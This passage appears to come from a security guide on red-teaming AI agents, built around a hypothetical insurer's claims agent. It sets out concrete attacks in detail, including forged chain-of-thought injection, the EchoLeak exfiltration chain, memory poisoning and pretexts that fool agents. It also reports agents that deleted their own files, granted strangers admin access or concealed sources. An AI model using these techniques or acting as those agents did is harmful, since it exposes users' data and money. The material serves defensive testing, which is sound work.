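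The ranking leaves out how likely each assumption is to be false, because the people who could estimate that are mostly the people who made the assumption. Harm is easier to judge. NIST reports that hijacking attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals, which included sending a harmless email and stealing a user's largest files. The theft succeeded less often, but NIST still advises defenders to take it seriously because it would do much more damage.

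Testing an assumption usually takes much less work than writing an attack. To check that customers' text can't reach the notes, the tester only has to put a harmless, unusual word in an email and search the notes for it. Writing an injection first would waste time, and if it failed, the tester wouldn't know whether the text never reached the notes or the agent ignored it.

AWS recommends a library of attack scenarios, each with a description, the control that should detect it and a criterion for success. It suggests basing the library on the lists of common risks published by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The library is useful for recording what a team finds, but because the lists cover only known risks, it is a poor starting point for finding new kinds of attack.

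### Three assumptions about the claims agent

For the insurer's agent, the drawing would show the paths by which customers' text gets back to the agent, and who can authorize payments (the clerk and the agent itself). Here are three assumptions the designers might have made, starting with the most harmful.

| Assumption | Harm if it is false | Cheapest test on a copy of the system |
|---|---|---|
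| The clerk's approval covers only the payment the clerk saw | An attacker changes the amount or the bank account after approval | Get a $2,000 claim approved, change the account number, and see where the money goes |
| A document that looks like the insurer's own comes from the insurer | False evidence supports small payments and the agent's advice on large ones | From a customer's account, upload a page laid out like an assessor's report, then ask the agent who confirmed the damage |
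| What a customer writes affects only that customer's claims | One person's text changes decisions about other people | Mention an invented nickname for a garage in an email, then see whether the agent uses it with another customer |

The order could change once the team knows more. For instance, if the agent keeps one set of notes for all customers, the assumption about customers' text should probably move up.

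None of these tests contains an instruction to the agent, and the approval test hardly involves the model. It tests for an old kind of software flaw, in which a program checks one thing and then acts on another. A tester with access to the test copy might find the flaw in ten minutes.

There is already evidence that agents can fail the test about documents. When OpenAI's GPT-Red attacked the vending-machine agent, the message that succeeded contained fake metadata identifying the sender as a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Whoever set up the agent had presumably assumed that only the messaging system could add such a label.

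Suppose the claims agent also fails, and tells the tester that an assessor has confirmed the damage. The attack may have worked because the agent accepts anything in a claim file, or only pages with the right letterhead, or only text that sounds like an assessor. To find out which, the tester could remove the letterhead and keep the words, then keep the letterhead and reword the text as a customer would write it. If only the rewording stops the attack, a filter that looks for forged letterheads would not help.

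The tester should then try the same text in an email and in a photograph, and attribute it to a clerk or the fraud department instead of an assessor. Four channels, three supposed senders and five wordings make 60 combinations. At 20 attempts each, that is 1,200 runs, so the automated tools should do these. A better fix than the filter would be to have the software record who uploaded each document and have the payment rules use that record, whatever the page looks like.

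Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack by listing the procedure (the steps the tester took) separately from the weakness that made those steps work. This separation is useful because a class of attack is a single weakness that many procedures can exploit. If a report contains only the procedure, engineers may block only the page used in that attack and leave the weakness in place.

If the company might switch to other models, it should widen the test to include them. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks written for the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attack that works on the most robust model available therefore probably works on the others too, while one that works only on the insurer's cheapest model may stop working after an upgrade.

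### Forged reasoning, a class found twice

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives an example of how one successful attack can be widened into a class of attacks. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Developers put labels in the text to separate this reasoning from the user's messages and from text returned by tools, and they train the model to give each source a different amount of authority. They assume that the model tells the sources apart by their labels.

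To test this, Ye and colleagues had an ordinary language model write a passage that imitated the target's chain of thought and concluded that the request was allowed. They added this forged reasoning to a user's message or a web page and sent it once, without revising it. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the models and 17% to 52% of the time against the other three, which belonged to the GPT-5 family.

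They also tried the attack on agents that were summarising a web page and had access to a file of secrets. With an ordinary injected command, most of the models uploaded the file in 2% of cases or fewer. When the command came with forged reasoning, every model uploaded it in between 56% and 70% of cases.

So far this was one very effective trick. Two further experiments showed what it depended on:

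- Ye and colleagues made the forged arguments absurd, so that permission depended on something like the colour of the user's shirt. The success rate was 60%, against 63% for plausible arguments, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered.
- They had another model rewrite the passages to keep the argument but remove the typical style of the target's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

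Style, then, accounted for most of the effect. To see why, Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical pieces of web text in different labels, so the classifier could learn only what a label does inside the model. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, it gave the passages of reasoning an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model represented text that sounded like its reasoning in much the same way as text labelled as reasoning.

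This explanation covers more than forged reasoning. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data with ordinary injections, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifier measured the least confusion about the source to 70% when it measured the most. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through a vendor's service can't run it. But anyone can rewrite an attack in a different style and see whether it still works. The result is also a good reason to take the forged assessor's report seriously. However, all six models in the attack experiments came from OpenAI, and models from other developers may behave differently.

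### Whether new classes come only from people

People were the first to publish this class of attack, and may have been the first to find it. Ye and Cui entered an early version in a public red-teaming challenge that OpenAI held on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes their entry, which included invented policies and an early form of the classifier. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that the challenge took place in August 2025 and had over 5,900 participants.

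GPT-Red also found this class of attack. OpenAI says it did so independently of Ye and colleagues' work, but doesn't say when. The Kaggle entry was public, so the model GPT-Red started from may have seen it in training, though there is no evidence that it did. If OpenAI's account is right, software as well as people can find a new class of attack.

The search in the study by Nasr and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Without specific guidance, it tried encodings, other languages, different file formats and disguises such as fake system logs. At a glance, the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. But a glance is weak evidence, and the search had little need to invent anything because known ideas, adapted to each defence, were enough to defeat it. Self-play, by contrast, gave GPT-Red an incentive to keep looking for new ideas.

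Another of Nasr and colleagues' attackers, which learned by trial and error, came closer to finding a new kind of attack. It targeted Data Sentinel, a defence that checks whether a piece of text can distract a model from repeating a secret key. The attacker found text that passed this check but still replaced the user's task, by redefining the task instead of telling the model to drop it. However, the researchers had helped the attacker by giving it the defence's published method.

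These cases suggest that software can find new classes of attack within a channel that people have already chosen, especially when the old attacks no longer work or someone explains the defence. Most companies can't reproduce GPT-Red's training, but they can give their automated attacker a description of the system and the list of assumptions, and ask it for ways to break each one. The case for using people is strongest where an assumption lies outside the text. For example, GPT-Red could not have discovered that an approval stays valid after the bank account changes.

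A newly discovered attack also loses value once a developer trains against it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of fake chain-of-thought attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. On several other sets of attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%. The tests differ, and grading errors lower some of the scores, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, training against known attacks seems to protect only partly against unfamiliar ones. If an insurer's agent already uses GPT-5.6, its experts will probably learn less from spending the next round on fake chain-of-thought attacks than from testing a new assumption.

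### Outside ideas, languages and local knowledge

People who work together for long enough come to share assumptions, which is one reason to bring in outsiders. In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a programme that involves universities, independent researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Microsoft explained that finding many of the most dangerous failures takes specialist knowledge, several languages or familiarity with a region, and that no internal team has all of these. It sought outside help even though its own team's members spoke 17 languages between them (Siva Kumar, 2025, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*).

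One part of EXTRA gives unconditional gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for a lab in a department of design and engineering. The lab studies the social side of safety. NYU (2026) reports a gift of the same size to a group concerned with the longer-term effects of very capable models.

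These are small sums for research, and the labs have no obligation to attack a Microsoft product. EXTRA therefore shows what Microsoft thinks its own team lacks, but it isn't yet evidence that outsiders find more. The Kaggle challenge is better evidence because it produced at least one new class of attack, though reviewers had to read more than 600 entries.

Translating known attacks into another widely used language may add little, and software can do it anyway. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The later stages of training, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests, were in English only, but the refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues are less sure that refusals carry over to languages with little training data. They also point out that what counts as harm differs between cultures,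 and a translated list of attacks won't capture those differences.

An insurer could do this in a day with a small group: a claims handler, a fraud investigator, a garage owner and a few speakers of its customers' languages. It could show them the list of assumptions and ask which ones are wrong. The garage owner might mention that repairers routinely send a revised invoice after the insurer has approved a claim. A change at that point would look normal to everyone, so the team should run the approval test with a revised invoice as well as a new bank account.

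## Attacks that take several steps

An insurer can also lose money to an attack in which no single step looks wrong. Suppose a policyholder uploads a forged assessor's report about a damaged roof. The agent pays nothing, but it saves a note saying that an assessor has inspected the house. A month later the policyholder claims $490 for a leak. The agent finds its note, treats the damage as confirmed and pays.

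This is an attack chain, a sequence of steps that each make the next one possible and together cause the harm. Tests of single steps tend to miss such chains. A test that uploads the forged report and then checks whether money has moved will record a failed attack. Another that starts from accurate notes and makes a small claim will show the agent paying correctly. Neither would detect the false note, which stays in storage until a later session.

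Attack chains can also cross from the model into ordinary software, which a different team usually tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees a similar gap in the hacking puzzles researchers set for AI models. Even the hardest puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack on a network links dozens of steps and can take experts weeks.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found a chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. An outsider could send one email and receive private data from the company, without the employee clicking on anything. The finders' own account, by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the email got past each safeguard:

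1. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
3. The page could load images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch other addresses on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own service. Browsers load images automatically, which is why nobody had to click.
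4. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer. The email asked its reader never to refer to it, and Copilot complied.

The researchers developed the attack in stages. Their first version worked only if the employee clicked a link, and a later one worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar website. A tester who had stopped at either version would have reported a much less serious problem.

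The attack also depended on Copilot retrieving the email when the employee asked about something else. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many office subjects, so that different pieces would match a wide range of questions.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

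*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production AI system. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Willison's description is more useful to a tester because it applies to any assistant and suggests where to block the attack. Copilot has to read private files and outside emails to do its job, but it has much less need to load images from addresses that the model has just written.

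Blocking one route for stolen data may leave another open. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI's servers sent the request carrying the stolen data, so monitoring software on the user's computer might not have detected it.

### Two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI worked with CAISI, the NIST centre that had tested agent hijacking, to look for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new software flaws. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, but then bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack.

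Under certain circumstances, the full chain would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The chain worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

OpenAI doesn't define the 50%, but it is presumably the share of attempts at the whole chain.

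A penetration tester who knew little about language models might have stopped at CAISI's first judgement and dismissed both flaws as unexploitable, and a specialist in prompt injection might never have found them. CAISI's team had both kinds of expertise and also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search.

A company should keep flaws it considers unexploitable on its list and record what protection prevents each one from being exploited. In the next round, experts can check whether an attacker who has hijacked the agent could now remove that protection.

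### Where to look for links

Most multi-step attacks on agents start with untrusted content, such as an email or an uploaded file. Automated tools already test that entry point heavily, so experts should spend more time on what happens to the content afterwards.

Memory deserves the closest look because it lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. Li and colleagues divide such attacks into an *inject* phase, in which the attacker gets malicious text into the agent's stored files, and a *trigger* phase, in which that text causes harm during a later task. Some assistants load these files into their system prompt, so they can end up treating text from a stranger's web page as standing instructions.

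Li and colleagues complain that many benchmarks start with files that are already poisoned, and so never test whether an outsider could have poisoned them. Their own tool, AutoRedClaw, tests the injection and the trigger, but separately. Its trigger tests start with text that the tool planted, which may differ from what an agent would have stored after a real injection. Multiplying the two success rates could therefore give the wrong success rate for the whole attack. The insurer's testers should upload the forged report, let the agent write the note in its own words, and start the next session with that note.

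Tool permissions that look safe individually can be unsafe in combination. For example, an agent that can both search claim files and send email can leak another customer's medical papers, which neither tool could do alone. Experts should therefore examine pairs of tools and ask what the output of one would let an attacker do with the other.

Identity and credentials determine how far a hijacked agent can go. Testers should find out whose account the agent uses, how long its logins last and whether it can create something that preserves that access. SecurityWeek describes a flaw in OpenAI's agent-building software that the security firm Zenity disclosed in June 2026. It let an attacker set up a hidden agent with access to services the user had already authorised. That agent then took instructions from the attacker's emails and sent back the results. OpenAI fixed the flaw within days.

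Attacks can also pass from one agent to another, which is easy to overlook. AWS lists coordination between agents, along with poisoned memory, among the problems that a generic application test misses. If the insurer used one agent to read documents and another to pay, the paying agent would receive only the first agent's summary, so a forged report's claims would appear to come from the first agent. The harmless marker word that testers used to follow a customer's text into the notes can also show whether text passes between agents and whether its origin gets lost.

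Experts should also look for conventional software flaws next to each of these links. In both EchoLeak and the ChatGPT Agent case, the attack on the model did serious damage only because flaws in ordinary software then let the attacker go further.

### Drawing the graph

A team can draw its findings as a graph, with a box for each step and an arrow wherever one step makes another possible. Suppose the insurer's payment software checks any assessor's report in the current claim against the company's own records, but ignores the agent's notes and older claim files. A forged report can then cause harm only later, through those notes or files. An attacker might use the report to confirm damage, or to establish that he handles a neighbour's claims and may see her papers.

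A path runs from a step that an outsider can start to one of the harms at the end. This small graph has nine paths:

| Step | What it makes possible | Paths through it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent believes a false statement in an email | False note | 2 |
| Agent accepts a forged report | False note, or false text in a claim file | 4 |
| Honest customer passes on a repair shop's false invoice | False text in a claim file | 2 |
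| Agent writes a false note | Later retrieval | 4 |
| False text enters a claim file | Later retrieval | 4 |
| Agent retrieves the false text in a later session | Small payment, or disclosure of a neighbour's papers | 8 |
| Attacker changes the bank account after approval | Payment to the wrong account | 1 |

An attacker has four ways to store false text and have the agent retrieve it, and each can lead to two harms, which makes eight paths. The ninth is the approval flaw from the previous section. Eight of the nine paths include retrieval, so removing that step blocks the most paths.

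One way to remove it and keep the notes is to extend the record of who uploaded each document, already suggested as a fix for forged reports, to cover who supplied each fact in a note. The payment and disclosure rules could then ignore facts that only a customer supplied. The change of bank account would still need its own fix, such as a fresh approval. In a larger graph, standard software can find the smallest set of steps whose removal separates every starting point from every harm, which mathematicians call a minimum cut.

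However, counting paths gives them all equal weight. One easy path to a large loss matters more than five that almost never work, so the team should add success rates and likely losses once it has them. The graph also includes only the links that somebody has thought of. If an expert discovers that the agent copies text from file names into its notes, the team needs to add another starting point to the graph, and the best place to cut may change.

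### What retries do to a small probability

Success rates for whole chains can look reassuringly low. Take the forged report again, with these invented rates:

- The agent accepts the report in 0.3 of attempts.
- If it accepts the report, it writes the false note in 0.5.
- If the note exists, a search during a later claim retrieves it in 0.2.
- If the agent has retrieved the note, it makes the small payment in 0.8.

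Each rate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the chance of completing all four steps in one pass is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

A real attacker can usually try again. If a step succeeds with probability *p* and the attacker gets *n* tries, the chance of passing it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Multiplying these chances over all the steps gives the probability of completing the chain. With ten tries at every step, it is:

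(1 − 0.7¹⁰) × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × (1 − 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 0.87

So the same chain succeeds about 87% of the time, while ten passes from the beginning would give only about a 22% chance of success. The rate is higher because an attacker who retries one step keeps whatever the earlier steps achieved. For example, once the false note exists, it remains until somebody deletes it.

The insurer can't limit every step equally, so it helps to see what one limit would achieve:

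| Tries allowed | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| Ten at every step | 87% |
| One at the payment, ten elsewhere | 69% |
| One at writing the note, ten elsewhere | 43% |
| One at accepting the report, ten elsewhere | 27% |
| One at retrieval, ten elsewhere | 19% |

A limit works best at the step with the lowest success rate, because that is where the attacker most needs the extra tries.

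The calculation assumes that tries at the same step are independent, and that a step's success rate doesn't depend on how the attacker passed the earlier ones. It also assumes that a failed try doesn't undo earlier progress or alert anyone. The first assumption is the most doubtful. For example, the search might always retrieve the note for one policyholder in five and never for the others, because of how it indexes their files. The average rate would still be 0.2, but ten tries would be no better than one, and the chain would succeed 19% of the time even without a limit. Testers can check for this by repeating the step in several scenarios and seeing whether the successes cluster in a few of them.

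A limit also has to be set on the right quantity. EchoLeak's single long email gave the attacker many chances at retrieval, so a limit on the number of messages would have done little. Similarly, a limit per policy is weak if the attacker can open five policies.

Alerts can provide much of the protection of a strict limit. In the insurer's chain, a failed retrieval would show up as a small claim that the agent refuses for lack of evidence. If each refusal has a 50% chance of raising an alert, and someone then stops the attacker before the next try, the chance of completing the chain falls from 87% to about 32%. Honest customers also have claims refused, often because they forgot a photograph, so sending the next small claim to a person would be kinder than blocking the customer.

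The insurer has to measure how often its alerts go off, because it can easily overestimate this. AISI had AI models attack a separate copy of its research platform that had the same defences. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system noticed some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

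Testing a chain only from end to end can also mislead. If the true success rate is 2.4%, a team that runs the whole chain 50 times has about a 30% chance of seeing no successes. A more efficient method is to save the state after each successful step and test the next step from there many times. The team still needs a few complete runs to confirm that the steps work together.

### How much AI agents can do

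Until recently, attacks with many steps were an obvious reason to hire people. *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports on an April 2025 hacking contest. Teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 easy problems, about as well as the 403 human teams, but people did far better on the final problems, which took several steps.

By December 2025 the gap had narrowed. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Their agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that hands tasks to sub-agents and a separate module that checks findings before submission. Each person and each version of ARTEMIS earned points for what they found in about ten hours, with more for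 difficult and severe findings.

One version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten people, and nine of its 11 findings were valid. It cost $59 an hour, nearly the same as the $60 that the paper's abstract gives for a professional. The abstract also gives a figure of $18 an hour for some versions, but the $18 version came seventh, and only about half of its findings were valid.

Eight of the ten people found that a remote console gave them control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS reached the same console, but reported only minor faults in its web settings and moved on. Lin and colleagues observed that the best people were more likely to build on a finding, which adds steps to an attack. When they gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. ARTEMIS therefore had more trouble recognising what was worth pursuing than carrying out the attack.

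The human testers missed things too. None of them broke into an old server that their browsers would not load, but ARTEMIS reached it from the command line.

The contest was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks. The university's staff also knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. The score added up separate findings, so it rewarded long chains only indirectly. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, argue that current benchmarks for such agents fail to capture open-ended exploration and strategic decisions. They propose scoring the weaknesses that agents find in complex targets, over repeated runs.

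Results from 2026 give stronger evidence that AI models can carry out long chains of attack steps. AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

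That network had weak defences. AISI's next targets were harder. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which AISI describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. It imitates a well-defended company, and its builders didn't plant any route through it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

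Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. For attacks on networks, Dheekonda's comment to Help Net Security in May that people are still better at new exploit chains already looks dated.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI intended. An insurer that uses a public version of the same model may also find that it refuses some of the work. Such refusals may not matter for long, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects models with comparable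 skills to be openly available to attackers as well as testers during 2027.

AISI's test of its own platform is closer to what an ordinary company could do. An agent started with a researcher's normal access and found a five-step route to other users' data, for less than £150 in model fees. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An insurer should now have an agent do this kind of search first, including the search for software flaws around the claims agent.

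### Goals and harms that people have to recognise

In all of these exercises, as with GPT-Red, people told the agents what to look for. In Zero Energy, the goal was to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password, which is easy to check. With a similar goal at the insurer, an agent might use its whole budget becoming administrator of the claims server, even though small false claims could cost the company more. Someone who knows the business has to decide which matters more.

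People also have to judge what the agents report. When AISI had a model review its source code, the model rated many of its findings high or critical. An experienced engineer found that many were less serious than that. Some were deliberate design compromises, and other parts of the system already dealt with some of the rest. Code review took the least effort to start, but it used the most human time overall of the three methods AISI tried.

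Harm that nobody defined in advance won't appear in the agents' reports. Suppose the forged report contains inflated repair prices, and the claims agent stores them in notes that it uses for every customer. The attacker's claim fails, so the test records no success, but the insurer overpays on hundreds of honest claims. A program that checks only payments to the attacker would miss this, whereas a claims manager reading the agent's later decisions might notice the inflated prices within minutes.

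The experts should therefore have a claims manager help choose the harms at the end of the graph before the agents start. Afterwards, they should read a sample of the failed runs together, including the notes those runs left behind.

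## Attacks that deceive people and AI systems together

So far the clerk who approves payments above $500 has mostly served as a safeguard, but an attacker can also get in by deceiving the clerk. Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over money, access or information, instead of breaking through software protections. It usually relies on a pretext, which is a false identity or story used to win trust, such as a caller's claim to be from the IT department.

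Agents give a social engineer more to work with, because they respond to stories too and because staff and agents rely on each other's word. This allows three patterns of attack:

- An attacker uses a pretext on the AI system itself. For example, someone writes to the claims agent as a policyholder's daughter, explains that her father is in hospital, and asks for his claim papers at a new address.
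- An attacker manipulates the AI system so that it misleads a person who trusts it. Text in a $4,000 repair invoice might lead the agent to tell the clerk that the photographs confirm the damage, and the clerk approves the payment.
- An attacker works on a person and the system in turn, so that each vouches for the other's false information. The attacker emails the agent that the clerk has agreed to a new bank account, and the agent makes a note of it. Then the attacker phones the clerk and says the new account is already on file. The clerk finds the note and confirms the change, which gives the agent a real approval to act on.

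### Pretexts that work on the agent

GPT-Red used a pretext of this kind, a forged administrator label, to attack the vending-machine agent. The machine stands in OpenAI's office, and its agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and three goals: cut an item's price, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practiced on a close simulation, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real agent and met all three goals. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the case in July 2026.

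Automated tools can therefore already use pretexts on an AI system, at least when they can practise first. An insurer can copy its claims agent and have software repeatedly try false identities on it, but it can't copy its clerks, the procedures they actually follow, or the way they hand work to each other and to the agent. Those have to be tested in a real organisation, by people who can judge how far to go.

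People are also good at finding pretexts that nobody has written down as a goal. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and had email accounts, memory files and access to a chat server.

One researcher took on the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already refused the researcher's requests, it noticed that the permanent user ID didn't match the owner's and refused again. The researcher then used the same name to open a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted its own memory and instruction files and gave the researcher administrative access.

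Simpler deceptions also worked. One agent refused to give out a social security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked to. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, after he said that time was running out. It then sent him the text of nine of the emails.

Guilt also worked on an agent that had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them rejected every remedy as too little. The agent first offered to remove a name, and eventually deleted its records of the researchers and agreed to leave the server, but its owner then told it to stay.

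Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, and didn't estimate how often they happen. The agents had very broad permissions, ran on buggy early software, and resisted some of the attempts. An insurer can't use these results to estimate a success rate, but it can borrow the methods, of which changing the channel looks the most useful. If the claims agent refuses the false daughter by email, testers should try her story again in a new chat, where the agent may have no record of the refusal.

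### The Instagram account takeovers

Criminals used the same approach on Meta's AI support assistant in spring 2026. According to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions for getting the assistant to reset other people's Instagram passwords circulated on Telegram. An attacker requested a reset, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code, which let the attacker choose a new password. Intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

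SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* gives Meta's count of 20,225 people potentially affected. The true number may be smaller, because some of them may have reset their own passwords. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that Meta's filing dates the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later.

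Meta and the security expert Bruce Schneier explained the failure differently. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the assistant worked as intended, but a bug in separate code meant that nothing checked whether the email address belonged to the account. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), published the day before, Schneier blamed the chatbot. He thought Meta had probably blocked this one tactic, but that many others remained and there was no way to block them as a class. He concluded that such chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for the job.

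Schneier is right about persuasion in general, but his conclusion goes further than the case requires. A chatbot can take reset requests if the software sends links only to the address already on file, because persuading the chatbot then can't change who receives the link. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* points to the missing control at Meta, where the assistant could change an account's address for someone who hadn't logged in, without confirmation from the old address.

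Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, seems to have stopped the attack. Meta's letter and the hackers quoted by Krebs on Security both support this, but The Decoder reported that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication.

For the claims agent, a change of bank account is equivalent to the new email address. Experts should list every request that changes where money or messages go, and check that ordinary software compares each one with the existing record. They should also find out how the victim would learn of the change. Some Instagram users told reporters they couldn't reach a human through support, which probably made it harder for Meta to notice the problem sooner.

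### How carefully people read what an agent shows them

When an attacker deceives the clerk through the agent, the insurer's protection depends on how closely the clerk reads the agent's requests. Several experiments have measured similar behavior, and most of the results are discouraging.

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, choosing the best job applicant, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's ranking. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% said yes or weren't sure. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Only 2.7% could describe the attack correctly.

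The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain. The finding that few people reported anything is harder to dismiss. Even with an alert that interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious, three-quarters reported nothing. Technical specialists did no better than anyone else.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a larger study, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had a commercial interest in the results, because it was about to make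 that check the default.

The testers were probably less careful than a clerk would be, because they weren't protecting their own work. Still, the human check added little to the automated one. People refused only six commands that the software allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. An insurer shouldn't expect its own software to do as well against false claims, because a false invoice, unlike a dangerous command, can look normal to both a program and a clerk.

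Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes. People seem to look harder at an occasional large decision than at a stream of small ones. If so, the insurer's clerks might review requests more carefully if they received fewer of them.

Approving a request can also be a reasonable mistake. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Eleven of its actions were part of the task and seven went beyond it. People who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the unnecessary ones. Some of the unnecessary actions looked helpful. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. None of the seven came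 from an attacker, so the 40.3% is only a rough guide to how people respond to attacks.

Yan had another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. This group blocked less overall than the people who had decided case by case. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests.

Other studies find much lower rates of misplaced trust. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the errors worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong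 advice.

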